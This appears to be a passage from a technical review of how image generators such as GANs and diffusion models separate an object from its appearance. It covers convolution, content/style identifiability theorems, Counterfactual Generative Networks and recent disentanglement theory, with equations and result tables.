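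Convolution, the operation in most layers of the GANs discussed earlier, applies the same weights at every position. If a pattern of activity at the lower left makes the next layer draw a door there, the same pattern at the lower right will make it draw a door at the lower right, apart from effects near the edges. The network gets much of its invariance to position this way, without learning it from images of doors in many places.

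A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, but nothing in its design makes the network use the same weights for wooden doors as for stone ones. The network may still learn to do so, because this is an efficient way to draw many kinds of door. Being able to insert a door in many materials is therefore stronger evidence of a general door variable than being able to insert one at many positions.

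Convolution can produce new pictures without separating object from appearance. In theory, a diffusion model that minimised its training error perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why real ones don't. If each part of the output depends only on nearby pixels, and the same rule applies everywhere, the network minimises its error by assembling a mosaic of local patches from different training pictures. Their formula closely predicted the pictures that trained convolutional networks produced, with a median $r^2$ of 0.94 to 0.96 on four sets of small images.

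A patch of a wooden door includes the door's shape and its grain. A network that works as Kamb and Ganguli describe could put that door on a barn it has never seen, but it could not make the door glass unless its training pictures contained patches of glass doors. However, the theory applies to networks made only of convolutions, and most text-to-image models also use attention, which connects distant positions.

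Many generators also tend to determine coarse features before fine ones. StyleGAN's early layers have too few positions to hold wood grain, and in a diffusion model, noise hides fine detail first. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) describes adding noise to a picture and letting a diffusion model remove it. With a little noise, only small details change. At a certain noise level, the probability that the picture keeps its class suddenly drops almost to chance, while the details keep changing gradually. Beyond that level, some details of the original picture can survive as parts of an object of a different class.

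That last result suggests that a network can use the same low-level features for different classes. But the distinction between coarse and fine features differs from the one between object and appearance. A door's red colour is a coarse feature because it covers a large area, yet it is part of the door's appearance, while the keyhole is a fine feature that helps to make the thing a door. A coarse-to-fine bias can separate the layout from the wood grain, but it gives no reason for the class to be separate from the overall colour.

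### Pairs of pictures that share content

More can be proved if pictures come in pairs. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, assume that two views of a scene have the same content $c$ but may differ in style:

$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s}).$$

The function $f$, which turns the factors into a picture, must be smooth and lose no information. All the factors must vary continuously, with almost no combination of values ruled out, and every style variable must have some chance of changing between the views. Content and style don't have to be independent. One version of the theorem then concerns a network $g$ that minimises

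$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(g(x)).$$

The first term makes the codes of the two views match, so the code can't depend on anything that might have changed between them. The second term, the entropy $H$, rewards codes that vary widely from picture to picture. This stops the network from giving every picture the same code and makes it encode everything that stayed fixed. If the code has as many numbers as there are content variables, it contains all the information about the content and none specific to the style.

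The guarantee applies only to the content as a block. If the content consists of class and shape, each number in the code may mix the two, just as rotation mixes width and redness. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives the example of eyes and noses mixed in one block, which makes it hard to transfer either of them separately to a new picture.

A code that contains only content can also predict style. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the code captured content almost perfectly in every setting. It explained 7% of the variation in style when content and style were independent, but 80% when style depended on content. Likewise, if most doors are wooden, a probe could read "wood" with good accuracy from a variable that represents only doors.

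The researchers also tested the method on rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, including teapots, cows and dragons. They made the views by cropping the pictures at random, distorting their colours, or both, and checked what a predictor could recover from the code. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect, and guessing the class would score about 0.14.

| Changes between the views | Class | Object's position | Background colour |
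|---|---|---|---|
| colours distorted | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| small crops and colours distorted | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the "content" was the background colour, and the code contained nothing useful about the class. This is probably because a small crop can miss much of the object but nearly always shows some background. When the colours changed as well, the network had to find something else that the views shared.

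"Content" here means whatever stays fixed within each pair. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the choice of changes determines what counts as content and style. If every pair kept the material and changed the object, the content would be "wood" and the style "door".

GANs and diffusion models don't normally train on such pairs, but captions provide something similar. Two photographs captioned "door" share the class and usually differ in material, so training favours connecting the word with what doors have in common. But nearly all photographs captioned "strawberry" also share the colour red. By this reasoning, red is part of the content of "strawberry", which fits the trouble FLUX.1 had drawing blue ones.

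### Separation built into the design

Instead of hoping that training will separate object and appearance, one can build a network from separate parts. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, used one part for an object's shape, one for its texture and one for the background. The shape part outputs a mask $m$ that is close to 1 on the object and close to 0 elsewhere. A fixed formula combines it with the texture $t$ and the background $b$:

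$$x = m \odot t + (1-m) \odot b.$$

All three parts start as copies of BigGAN. During training they receive the same class label and random numbers, and together they must reproduce the picture BigGAN draws from those inputs. After training, each part can receive its own label, so the network can draw a mushroom with the texture of a barrel in front of a grey whale's usual background. With 1,000 classes and three parts, there are a billion combinations of labels.

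Each part also has its own loss. The shape part must produce a clear mask that neither fills the picture nor vanishes. The texture part must match patches taken from inside the object, and the background part must remove the object. Sauer and Geiger switched these losses off one at a time and assessed picture quality with the Inception score, which uses a classifier to measure how recognisable and varied the pictures are. Higher scores are better, and BigGAN scored 202.9.

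| Loss switched off | Inception score | Average value of the mask |
|---|---|---|
| none | 130.2 | 0.3 |
| shape | 85.9 | 0.2 |
| texture | 198.4 | 0.9 |
| background | 195.6 | 0.1 |
| match with BigGAN's picture | 38.4 | 0.3 |

Without the texture loss, the mask covered nearly the whole picture, and the texture part drew everything, including the background. Without the background loss, the background part drew everything. Both times, the pictures became almost as good as BigGAN's. Training the network to make good pictures therefore didn't push it to keep the parts separate, and separating them made the pictures somewhat less realistic. This is partly because each part began as a complete BigGAN, so the easiest solution was for one part to draw everything.

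The finished network has a separate variable for shape only because Sauer and Geiger put one there. They assumed the structure of the pictures was known and gave the network a formula that matched it. By contrast, nobody specified the door units of a GAN, and they might not have appeared. Sauer and Geiger's network shows that separate parts are enough to draw many unusual combinations, but not that ordinary generators work this way.

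Even this separation does not provide a general variable for material. The texture part takes a class as input, so it can produce "the texture of a strawberry", but it has no input for "red" or "glass". Its textures also keep some of the object's structure, such as the position of an eye.

The design helps most when objects and appearances almost always occur together. Sauer and Geiger also trained a version from scratch on handwritten digits whose colour depended on the digit, and it drew digits in colours they never had in training. An ordinary variational autoencoder with a penalty for mixing factors couldn't draw a green zero when every zero in its training pictures was red.

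### Recent theory on diffusion models and text

Diffusion models need similar help, according to Wang, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?* They analyse a model that receives the style $G$ as a label and must work out the rest of the picture by itself. It stores what it finds in a variable $\hat{Z}$, and a penalty limits how much information about the picture $\hat{Z}$ may contain:

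$$L + \gamma \max\big(I(\hat{Z};X) - \rho,\; 0\big).$$

Here $L$ is the usual denoising error, $I$ is the amount of information $\hat{Z}$ contains about the picture $X$, and $\rho$ is the limit on $I$. If $\rho$ is just large enough for the content, storing the style in $\hat{Z}$ would waste space, because the model already gets the style from the label. Under further assumptions, including that content and style are independent, Wang and colleagues prove that $\hat{Z}$ contains almost no information about the style.

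This still doesn't guarantee that $\hat{Z}$ is the content. The variable "pair" from the doors and windows is independent of the material and takes no more space than the object, so it would pass the test. Yet a model that kept the pair and changed the material would turn a wooden door into a stone window. Wang and colleagues call this kind of problem content distortion. They address it by adding training pictures with the same content in a different style, much like the pairs in the earlier theorem.

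In one experiment, a model had to give digits a coloured background without ever seeing a grey digit paired with its coloured version. Without an extra loss term, it copied the grey picture. When an extra loss term made it rely more on the colour label, it added the colour and kept the digit's shape. A diffusion model can therefore fail to separate even two simple factors if nothing in its training encourages it to.

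Other theorists replace the assumption that factors are independent with assumptions about how factors change the picture. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by how they change the picture, so its results hold even if the factors usually occur together. Some of these results, like the theorem about pairs, recover only blocks of factors.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) identifies single factors without labels under two conditions. Different factors must change the picture in directions at right angles to each other, and every combination of their values must be possible. The first condition rules out the 45-degree rotation. For example, if width changes a two-pixel picture by (2, 0) and redness changes it by (0, 1), those changes are at right angles. The rotated variables change it by (1.41, −0.71) and (1.41, 0.71), which are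 not at right angles because their dot product is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 instead of zero.

If width and redness had equally large effects, the rotated changes would be at right angles too. The second condition can then help. If both factors vary between −1 and 1, their combinations fill a square, which the rotation turns into a diamond. At one tip of the diamond, one rotated variable has its highest value and the other can only be zero, so the rotated variables can't take every combination of values.

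Both conditions are doubtful for objects and materials in photographs. Changing a door from wood to glass affects many of the same pixels as changing it into a window, and there is no reason for the two changes to be at right angles. Many combinations of object and material, such as stone strawberries, are also missing from photographs.

Text can supply some of the missing information. In *SmartCLIP* (2025), several captions of the same picture mention different but overlapping things, such as a bear in all of them and a chair in only one. Matching each caption only to the part of the picture's code that it describes can separate the concepts, provided the captions are varied enough. For a wooden door, some captions would have to mention the door but not the wood, and others the wood but not the door. The method is for models that match pictures with text, but varied captions presumably help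 text-driven generators in the same way.

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, make the strongest claim for text-to-image models. They treat a caption as the top of a hierarchy, with abstract visual concepts below it and fine details at the bottom, and they match the levels to the amount of noise in the diffusion process. Under their conditions, each learned variable $\hat{Z}_i$ corresponds to exactly one true variable:

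$$\hat{Z}_i = h_i\big(Z_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

where $h_i$ is invertible and $\pi$ only changes the order. This goes beyond recovering a block, because no variable mixes two concepts. It would also allow shared variables for appearance, and Kong and colleagues give the example of one "furry texture" for both cats and pandas.

The guarantee relies on the assumption that the simplest explanation of the pictures is the true one. In practice, this means each concept connects directly to only a few others, which Kong and colleagues enforce with sparse autoencoders. Their theorem therefore supports using sparse features, but only if real pictures have this structure, which the pictures alone can't confirm.

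*Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) uses a second network to recover separate factors from the activity of a diffusion model whose weights stay fixed. The second network needs additional information, such as the order of frames in a video or a record of outside influences on the scene. The proof assumes that the activity preserves all the information about the factors, but not that it already keeps them separate.
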